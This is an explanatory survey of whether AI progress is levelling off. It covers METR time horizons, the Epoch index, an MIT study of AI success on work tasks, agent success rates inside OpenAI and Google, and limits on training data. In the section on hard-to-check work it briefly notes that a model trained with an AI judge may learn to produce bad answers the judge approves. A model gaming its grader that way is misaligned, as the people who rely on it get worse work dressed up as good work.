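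The November update included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime sceptic of extrapolating from benchmarks, was not surprised by the results. He welcomed the more creative tests and called for much more work on the question.

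These results show that performance is low, but to find a ceiling, METR would have to repeat the tasks with several generations of models and see their scores stop rising. The evaluation-design task could also miss progress, because if one model's designs were hopeless and its successor's were nearly good enough, both would count as having produced nothing useful. METR found some evidence that progress extends beyond software, with similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were at very different levels. But it also found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

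### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check that does not depend on METR's tasks or its human times. It combines scores from many benchmarks with item-response theory, a statistical method for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. In the simplest version, the expected score is:

p = σ(ability − difficulty)

Under this formula, raising ability by about 0.95 lifts a model from 95% to 98% on an easy test and from 12% to 26% on a hard one. The gain looks small on the first test only because that test is nearly saturated. As long as some models have taken both tests, the method can place the tests on one scale with no maximum. Researchers can then add harder tests as models approach the top score on the old ones.

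Scores of this kind do not show a plateau either. Cotra reports that METR used Anthropic's internal version of the index to study progress at the company. The index rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, whereas growth past an inflection point would be slowing. This is one company's record, and Anthropic withheld most of the other evidence that METR found informative.

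Like time horizons, the index has the weakness that it depends on which tests researchers choose to build. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of capability and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, had not sped up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

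The index also has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it is broader than a time horizon but harder to interpret. People sometimes convert index scores into time horizons, but Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the converted figures are dozens of times longer than the horizons OpenAI and Google have measured on their own work. The index is therefore better evidence that capability is still rising than of how much the rise matters in practice.

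### Alexander's argument and the Lindy rule

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agrees that every exponential must eventually level off, but he objects to people who assume that it will happen soon. He gives three examples of forecasts that predicted a leveling-off too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they continued to fall. Successive editions of the World Energy Outlook forecast that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued. Finally, the next AI model to be released exceeded the S-curve of Ge and colleagues.

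These cases show that experts can wrongly take a long rise as a sign that it will soon end, but not how often they do so, because Alexander chose cases where the forecasts failed. But in his own example of the airspeed record, a forecaster who predicted in 1976 that the record would stop rising would have been right.

Alexander's second step is a default forecast for people who do not trust any detailed model of AI progress. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. The rule gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend will end within two.

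The 22% follows from one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. Let T be its total length and u the fraction that has already passed, so that u = 7/T. If every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then:

P(T > 9) = P(u < 7/9) = 7/9

The chance that the trend lasts another s years is 7/(7 + s), which falls to one half when s is seven. The chance that it ends within two years is therefore 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%.

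This is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of surviving another s years is (7/(7 + s))^α, with α equal to 1. Alexander describes the rule as a statement about how long a process lasts "on average", but with α at 1 the median remaining life is seven years and the mean is infinite. For the mean to be seven years, α has to be 2, which makes the chance of an end within two years 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

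The starting date matters even more. Alexander mentions GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, as another possible starting point, and one could also start with the first reasoning models in 2024.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years (α = 1) | Same chance with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

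The last row is a serious alternative because Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend "changes shape". If the shorter doubling times since 2024 are a change of shape, the current trend began then. A further speed-up would also be a change of shape, so each percentage includes the chance of a speed-up as well as a plateau.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. Someone who walks past a geyser has no reason to arrive at any particular stage of its cycle, but people pay attention to AI because it has improved so much and attracted so much money, which may make some stages more likely to be observed than others. The rule also leaves out information such as how many data centres companies are building and what they cost. Alexander accepts this and offers the rule only as a fallback. He says that forecasters who study such inputs expect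 that companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years.

Even a correct date for the end of the trend would not establish how high the ceiling is. If a 40-hour horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 400 hours after one year and 4,000 hours after two, equivalent to two years of full-time work.

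## How often AI succeeds at ordinary work tasks

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks that a program can score. But for much paid work, only someone who knows the job can tell whether the result, such as a reply to a complaint or a lesson plan, is good enough. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, asked such people to judge AI's work on 6,648 tasks from across the US economy. In the July 2026 version, AI models produced usable work 60% of the time and did only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones.

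### How workers rated the models

The researchers began with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks that a language model could speed up by at least 10%, which were 11,768 of the 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do it. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words.

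The judges were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each judge first confirmed that an example was realistic and representative, then rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. Judges also estimated how long the task would take a person, and the median estimate was 2.75 hours.

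Ratings ran from 1 to 9, based on how a hypothetical manager would see the answer. A rating of 1 to 3 meant the answer needed substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing (augmentation). The manager could use an answer rated 7 or higher as it stood, so the study treats 7 as the threshold for potential automation. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60% were at least 7, about 50% were at least 8 (the level of an average worker), and 27% were 9 (better than average).

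### How much harder longer tasks are

To relate success to task length, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

p = σ(α + β·log₁₀ T)

Here p is the chance of a rating of at least 7, T is the time a person would need, and σ is the same function as in METR's success curve. The expression in brackets is the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). With T in minutes, the best fit has α = 1.02 and β = −0.27.

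A task that takes ten times as long has a log₁₀ T one unit higher, so its log-odds of success are 0.27 lower. For example, a 60% success rate has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and log-odds of 0.405. Subtracting 0.27 leaves 0.135, which corresponds to a success rate of 53.4%, a drop of 6.6 percentage points. The fitted curve gives success rates of 63% for a one-hour task, 57% for a ten-hour task and 50% for a hundred-hour task.

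METR's data produce a much steeper curve. When the MIT researchers fitted the same equation to them, β was −1.08, which means a 60% success rate would fall to 34% for a task ten times as long. Most of the difference remained when they excluded METR's very short tasks, which gave a β of −0.99. Errors in the judges' time estimates would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.

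The researchers think the type of work matters more. In one of their models, a task fails at the first fatal error in a chain of steps that depend on one another. The curve is steep if longer tasks have much longer chains, as a large program may. Many office tasks get longer without becoming more fragile in this way. Writing ten product descriptions takes ten times as long as writing one, but a mistake in one need not spoil the others.

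### Sudden and gradual automation

The slope affects how workers would experience progress. Suppose an old model succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, and a new model has ten times its time horizon. The table compares a hypothetical steep curve (β = −4) with one as flat as the MIT study's.

| Task length | Steep curve: old model | Steep curve: new model | Flat curve: old model | Flat curve: new model |
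|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% | almost 100% | 57% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 98% | 50% | 57% |
| 10 hours | 2% | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 100 hours | almost 0% | 2% | 37% | 43% |

On the steep curve, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave, nearly all the improvement is in tasks that take one to ten hours. People who do that work could see AI go from useless to competent within one or two releases. On the flat curve, which they call a rising tide, every kind of task gains six or seven points. The change isn't sudden for anyone, but few people who work with text can avoid it by moving to longer tasks.

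The example also shows why a time horizon is a poor measure of progress when the curve is flat. In the MIT data, the length of task that frontier models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend, but a tenfold increase in length corresponds to a difference of only a few percentage points in success rate. The researchers therefore prefer to track the success rate.

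A comparison of older and newer models supports the gradual pattern. Frontier models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, but mostly on short tasks.

Even with a flat curve, some workers could see sudden changes. The curve averages thousands of tasks, and it may be flat because task length has little to do with what makes office work hard for AI. If the main obstacle is, say, reconciling conflicting instructions, a model that learned to do this could master a whole group of tasks at once. Because those tasks vary in length, the jump wouldn't show up in the curve. The study found broadly similar improvements across most job families, so any such jumps probably affected groups of tasks narrower than a job family.

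### Differences between occupations

Success rates varied less between occupations than the public debate about exposed and safe jobs might suggest. These are seven of the 22 job families in the study:

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | −0.34 |
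| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 0.06 (not significant) |

Repair work scores highest because the study leaves out purely physical tasks, so its score covers a mechanic's paperwork and advice. Programmers' tasks score below average even though coding is one of AI's strongest fields. Their tasks are long, and the models had to answer in a single piece of text without opening files or running code.

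Longer tasks were significantly harder in half of the job families, with slopes between −0.14 and −0.39, while the rest had no clear relationship between length and difficulty. For legal work, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so length does not explain its low score. The legal estimate comes from only 600 ratings, compared with 5,755 for computing and mathematics.

### Why the last few points take longest

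In the second quarter of 2024, frontier models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, that had risen to more than 70%. For tasks that take a person between five minutes and 24 hours, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

To project this forward, the researchers assume that the log-odds of success keep rising by a constant amount δ each year. The success rate then changes at this speed:

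dp/dt = δp(1 − p)

This is Verhulst's equation with a ceiling of 100%. A gain of 10 points a year near the middle of the curve implies a δ of about 0.4. With the same δ, the success rate rises by 3.6 points a year at 90% and by 0.4 points a year at 99%. The success rate therefore follows an S-curve even if the models' underlying ability improves at a steady pace forever.

The projection puts AI's success rate on most tasks at 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for better work.

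In a simpler calculation, the failure rate starts at 30% in the third quarter of 2025 and halves every two and a half years, so it falls more slowly as it approaches zero.

| Date | Failure rate | Success rate | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late summer 2025 | 30% | 70% | – |
| Early 2028 | 15% | 85% | 15 points |
| Mid-2030 | 7.5% | 92.5% | 7.5 points |
| Early 2033 | 3.8% | 96.2% | 3.8 points |
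| Mid-2035 | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 points |
| Early 2038 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.9 points |

The researchers' own equation is a little more optimistic, because in it the failure rate halves faster as failures become rare. It predicts near-perfect success at average-worker quality by around 2035.

The delay matters more when mistakes cost more. Suppose that nobody checks the AI's work and that each failure costs c times as much as each success saves. Automation then pays only if the success rate is above c/(1 + c). For a product description, a failure might cost no more than a success saves, so 50% is enough. If a failure costs nine times as much, the threshold is 90%, which the simple calculation reaches in mid-2029. If it costs 99 times as much, as a wrong drug dose easily could, the threshold is 99%, which the calculation reaches more than eight years later. Some regulations require even higher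 reliability.

A firm can start using AI sooner by having someone check every answer, but this takes time and turns automation back into augmentation. It works best where checking is much quicker than doing the task. But a lawyer may take almost as long to find the one wrong clause in a long contract as to draft the whole contract.

Mertens and colleagues describe their projection as an upper bound, because the computing power behind recent progress may become too expensive to keep expanding. But progress may exceed the projection. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and METR's time horizons have since grown at least as fast as before. The projection also depends more on the choice of equation as success rates approach 100%, where the study has no data, although an alternative curve gave similar results.

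### What the ratings leave out

The 60% figure covers only some of the work tasks in O*NET, because GPT-4 screened out 37% of them and the study has so far collected ratings for 58% of the rest. The figure also averages over all 41 models, including small and old ones, so it understates what the best systems could do even in 2025.

Other features of the study make AI look more capable than it would be in an office. Each example came with everything the model needed, whereas an employee often has to find the relevant file first or ask a colleague what the client wants. The lead author, Matthias Mertens, told Murray in *How will AI automation hit* that the success rates do not mean that the same share of tasks "can or should be automated today". The 150-word limit on each example may also have flattened the curve, because a week-long project that someone can describe so briefly is probably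 simpler than most.

The judges chose to take part and picked tasks from a list for their occupation. The researchers could not directly verify most judges' work experience, although the judges they could verify gave similar answers. After quality checks, they discarded and replaced about 43% of the original data. Even a careful judge who spends a few minutes reading the answer to a ten-hour task might miss a subtle error, which a real manager might discover only when a customer complained.

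### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe what happens when the work is real, since their own researchers use AI agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention:

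| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The MIT study's curve gives about 60% and 58% for tasks of these lengths, averaged over much weaker models. OpenAI's research is probably harder than typical office work, and its agents had to work in an existing codebase instead of from a self-contained description. The type of task also mattered a lot. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing the inference and serving code that runs finished models for users.

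Failure rates fell faster than in the MIT data, however. On tasks of two to four hours, the rate fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, a pace that would halve it in about 14 months. The halving time for the longer tasks is about 17 months, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years in the MIT study. But these data cover only seven months at one company, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

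eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to data OpenAI released earlier in the autumn. At that length, augmentation was therefore more common than automation. The Rundown AI adds that the success charts in that release excluded uncertain outcomes, which would make the agents look more successful than they were if most of those outcomes were failures. Agents can also be expensive to use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

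*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for a new model, similarly found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. It found that AI was automating some components while people remained involved.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam used the two companies' data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do at work. He compared the companies' internal 80% time horizons with benchmark horizons, which he got by converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR's horizons. On 1 September 2026, the best available model had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

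Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The table above suggests that progress at the same company can look fast or slow, depending largely on the success rate used to define the horizon. The horizons can be roughly estimated by placing each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a logistic curve through the two points. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to more than two hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones.

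One of the three objections from critics that Naam lists is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. The index does seem to inflate the gap, because METR's 50% horizon of about one working week for recent models would normally go with an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours, not 26.7. But the gap is more than a hundredfold, and neither this correction nor the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered comes close to removing it.

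Another objection is that Anthropic, which has published much less about its internal use, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Comparing the best model from any company with the work of agents at OpenAI would then mix a difference between companies with a difference between tests and real work. When Naam matched each company's internal data with the benchmark estimate for the same model, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Such a lead might therefore explain much of the difference between 33 and 133, but not the ratio of 33 that remains when both figures are for the same OpenAI model.

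The third objection is that some real requests are impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% are impossible, even a perfect agent completes only 75%, so it has no 80% horizon. Impossible requests affect a 50% horizon much less. Nobody can say how much of the gap these requests explain without counting them, but a constant share of them would not make progress look slower than it was.

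Differences in how the two sides measure human time may matter as much as any of these. METR's scale is based on the times of outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to repair its software. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would need, 12 minutes of their time could equal 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. That conversion is based on only a handful of repairs at one organisation. OpenAI could test it by timing outsiders on a sample of its internal tasks.

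## How much training data is left

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pre-training quadruples each year. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge collection of text. If capability depends on both text and computing power, and only computing power can keep growing quickly, capability could level off while chips are still plentiful.

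### How loss falls as data grow

Researchers measure pre-training by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a formula for it, known as the Chinchilla law after a model from the same paper:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found errors in the original fit and re-estimated the constants as E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

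With these constants, ten times as much data cuts the last term by 57%. Going from 1 trillion tokens to 10 trillion lowers the loss by 0.048, and the next two tenfold increases lower it by 0.021 and 0.009.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), and a given number of FLOP produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with 100 times the computing power should therefore train a model ten times larger on ten times as much data. The table compares this developer with one who has only 10 trillion tokens and so can only enlarge the model.

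| Computing power (FLOP) | Data, if they grow too | Loss | Loss with data stuck at 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 10 trillion tokens | 1.895 | 1.895 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 100 trillion tokens | 1.851 | 1.862 |
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 1,000 trillion tokens | 1.832 | 1.855 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.854 |

The second developer gains about as much from 10,000 times the computing power as it would from 50 times if it had enough text. Even with unlimited computing power, it would remain slightly behind a rival with 100 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

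The true penalty may be larger. Under the Chinchilla law, a shortage of data raises every model's loss by the same amount, whatever its size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on small, repeated datasets and found that the shortage raised loss more in larger models. All these experiments used far smaller models than today's best, so the figures for 10²⁷ FLOP and above are extrapolations. Capability could still improve after pre-training loss stops falling, because developers continue to train models by other methods after pre-training.

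### The stock of human-written text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known estimate of the supply of training data in *Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI paper they later revised. They used Google's index to measure the public web at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text per page and roughly four bytes per token. They converted images and video into equivalent text tokens.

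| Source | Median estimate, in trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | – |
| Video | 1,350 | – |

Much of this text is spam, duplication or gibberish. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates, and that training on it repeatedly could multiply its effective size by three to five, giving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so a single training run would need the whole stock in about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Overtraining, which uses extra data to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run, would bring that date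 forward by a year.

The first version of the forecast, Epoch's *Will we run out of ML data?*, projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The revision gave a later date because it counted carefully filtered web pages as high-quality text and allowed for training on the same text more than once.

Later figures are close to the revised ones. In *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI considers it plausible that public text will run out before 2027. The blogger willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, puts the useful public stock at about 300 trillion tokens. An October 2026 article in a Chinese science newspaper, *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), still gave Epoch's range of 2026 to 2032.

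Developers rarely publish the size of their training sets any more, but computing power gives a rough estimate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of C calculations needs √(20C/6) tokens, which is about 58 trillion here if OpenAI used it all for pre-training. That is a seventh of the effective stock of 400 trillion. If no text is repeated, however, the good text on the indexed web is only 50 to 200 trillion tokens, so a run of this size might already use most of it. If computing power keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, a run would need the full 400 trillion tokens in about 2029, or 2028 with fivefold overtraining.

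Developers are already behaving as if good text were scarce. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (钛媒体, July 2026) reports that AI companies are buying old books in bulk, with single orders ranging from a thousand books to a million, and that booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. The shortage is worse outside English. Chinese accounts for just 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

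### Repeating and filtering text

The cheapest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much a repeated token is worth. They fitted this formula for effective data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. With that value, four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and the limit for any number of passes is 16 times. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion.

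A model that makes too many passes over the same training text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues prevented this by strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to 30 times its usual level. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. However, their experiments used only 200 million tokens, and nobody has shown publicly that the saving holds at a hundred thousand times that scale.

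*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports experiments in which R* shrank as models grew. At 20 tokens per parameter, its formula gives an R* of about 4 for the largest model trained, which had 600 million parameters, and extrapolates to about 1.5 for one with 7 billion. If the decline continues, Epoch's allowance for repetition is too generous for frontier models. The 8.7-billion-parameter test is some evidence against such a steep decline, because that model lost very little from four passes.

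Filtering raises the average quality of text but leaves less of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which the best results came from discarding half of a deduplicated dataset. They expect only modest gains from better selection, and mention one method that was worth about as much as 20% more data. Filtering also becomes less useful at larger scales, because a developer with a large budget soon has to repeat the best text so often that new text of mediocre quality would improve the model more. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites research that found this trade-off. In experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, adding computer code helped more than filtering, and could double the effective number of tokens even for tasks in ordinary language.

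### Images, video and private text

By Epoch's estimates, images and video together hold about three times as many tokens as the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that this was too little to prevent a bottleneck, because demand growing 2.4-fold a year would quickly overtake it. *AI in 2030* suggests that such data might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. The estimates differ partly because there is no agreed rate for converting a second of video into tokens. It is also unclear how much training on video improves a model at, say, drafting contracts. The measured effect is small so far. Villalobos and colleagues cite one study that found some benefit from training on an even mix of text and another kind of data.

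Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens of mostly private text. Using all of it would delay running out of training data by only about a year and a half, and would gravely violate users' privacy.

### Synthetic text and model collapse

AI systems can also write training data, and they can produce enough of it. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. It is harder to get text that a new model can learn something from.

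One common method is to have a model rewrite web pages as textbook passages, tables, or questions and answers. The prompts in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) include the instruction "Only restate what is already in the text." Rewriting adds no facts, but it removes clutter and presents the same fact in several forms. Qin and colleagues cite two measurements of the benefit. In one, rephrased text made pre-training about three times faster. In the other, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times faster.

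A speed-up saves computing power, but developers may not be able to keep gaining from rewriting the same pages. When Qin and colleagues generated up to 16 paraphrases of each document, the benefit levelled off, and they project that it would be negligible for models with 7 billion parameters or more. However, they used a small model to write the paraphrases, and a stronger one might do better.

The best-known danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models become steadily more uniform and less accurate, losing rare facts long before common ones. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare disease. If a model reproduces this rate perfectly and writes 10,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. The successor would then never learn of it, and neither would any later model in the chain.

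This kind of collapse depends on each generation's text replacing the previous generation's. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the problem. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) stresses tying synthetic text to a human source, and *No Model Required* (2026) filters the text by its entropy rate, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

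Mixing real and synthetic data may slow the damage without removing it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves for simplified models that even a small share of synthetic data can do lasting harm as datasets grow, because the number of flawed examples grows too. A single round of training on synthetic text may still do little damage. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) trained a small model on different mixtures, and its average score on six tasks was 33.6% with a quarter synthetic text and 32.7% with only synthetic text. The margin of error on individual tasks was usually more than a percentage point. The proof also assumes that nobody checks the synthetic data, while the next method depends on checking it.

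### Learning from automatic checks

In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, a model attempts the same problem many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in its successful attempts. The problem, the tools the model may use and the scoring program form an environment. People need to supply only the problem and a way to check the answer, and the model generates the rest of its training data.

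Training a model on its own checked answers needs little human text. According to *AI in 2030*, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems to train its R1 model. From these, the model generated trillions of tokens, on the order of 100,000 for every human one. The process avoids model collapse because checking the answers adds information the model lacked about which of its attempts were right. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, similarly learned by playing against itself.

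The problems also have to be neither too hard nor too easy. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, which training can then reinforce. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%. A problem that it always solves is equally useless when training works by comparing good attempts with bad ones. Better models therefore need harder problems, and willdepue writes that developers are quickly running out of them. *AI in 2030* adds that a model might never generate a method too different from what it learned in pre-training, however often it tries.

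### Work that is hard to check

This kind of training favours verifiable tasks because it needs a grade for every attempt. Grading a thousand versions of a marketing plan would take a thousand expert opinions or a thousand launches, and even the sales figures would depend partly on luck.

Developers can use another AI model as the judge, but a judge's mistakes matter most on hard tasks. Suppose only 5% of a model's answers to a hard task are good, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it approves 45 good ones and 95 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to bad work. If half the answers were good, only 10% of the rewards would go to bad work. The model may also learn to produce the kinds of bad answers the judge tends to approve.

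There is little public evidence on how well such training works. Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether the success of synthetic data in mathematics and programming would carry over to fields where checking is harder, and *AI in 2030* still calls it uncertain how broad the benefits will be. METR's weak results on tasks that need judgement point to a gap between the two kinds of field. But workers in the MIT study saw models improve steadily at ordinary office tasks, few of which a program could score. Some of that progress may have come from skills that models learned on verifiable tasks, but the study can't separate this from the effects of larger models and human feedback.

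### Data compared with computing power, money and electricity

*AI in 2030* extends recent trends to the end of the decade and asks what might interrupt them.

| Input | Recent growth per year | In 2030, if the trend continues | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training run | 4 to 5 times | About 10²⁹ FLOP | Supply of chips and money |
| Training data | 2.7 times | More synthetic data, images and video | Whether these teach valuable skills |
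| Cost of training a frontier model | 2 to 3 times | Billions of dollars, on hardware worth hundreds of billions | Investors' confidence |
| Electricity for the largest training run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts | Building supply fast enough |

The report finds that none of the four constraints is likely to stop growth before 2030. It describes data as a surmountable problem and investment as the largest uncertainty, because developers can buy chips and power plants only while investors expect AI to earn the money back. Computing power is keeping up so far. If GPT-6 Astra took about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, growth of 3.2 times a year would be enough to reach 10²⁹ in 2030.

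The Chinchilla law gives some support for ranking data below money as a limit on progress. A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would ideally use about 580 trillion tokens. If the developer had only the equivalent of 100 trillion, it could compensate by making the model about six times larger than the ideal size. The model would then reach the same loss as one trained with ample text and somewhat less than half the computing power. If computing power grows four- to fivefold a year, the shortage would cause a delay of six or seven months. The findings of Xu and colleagues suggest that the real delay would be longer. Such a large model would also be expensive to run. Still, in this calculation a shortage of text slows progress gradually, whereas a collapse in investment could halt the growth of computing power within a year or two.

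willdepue nevertheless calls data the binding constraint on automating the economy. The essay estimates that AI companies already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data and expects more than $100 billion by 2030. Its argument is mostly about coverage, while Epoch's is about volume. A developer could have enough tokens to keep every chip busy and still have almost none that record how an insurance firm settles a disputed claim.

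## Data from particular jobs and the order of automation

An insurer that wants to automate disputed claims can start with a model that can already apply insurance law and write clear letters. But the model lacks information about how this insurer settled similar cases last year, which garages inflate their invoices, and when an experienced claims handler would rather pay than argue. If such information determines how well AI does a job, AI should first take over the work that leaves the most usable records.

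### What public text leaves out

Task-specific data are records of how people do a particular kind of work that can be used to train AI to do it. Firms own many of these records. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes how companies that build customer-service assistants often ask a client for recordings of its best agents, so that the model can copy how they solve problems.

Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is easier to use than to explain. In a survey of 1,039 US workers by Cullen and colleagues, more than 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients and managing projects that went beyond their firm's documents and training materials. Workers may overrate their expertise, but these materials surely leave some of it out. Physical skill is even harder to find in text. A plastering manual, for example, doesn't record how hard a plasterer presses on the trowel.

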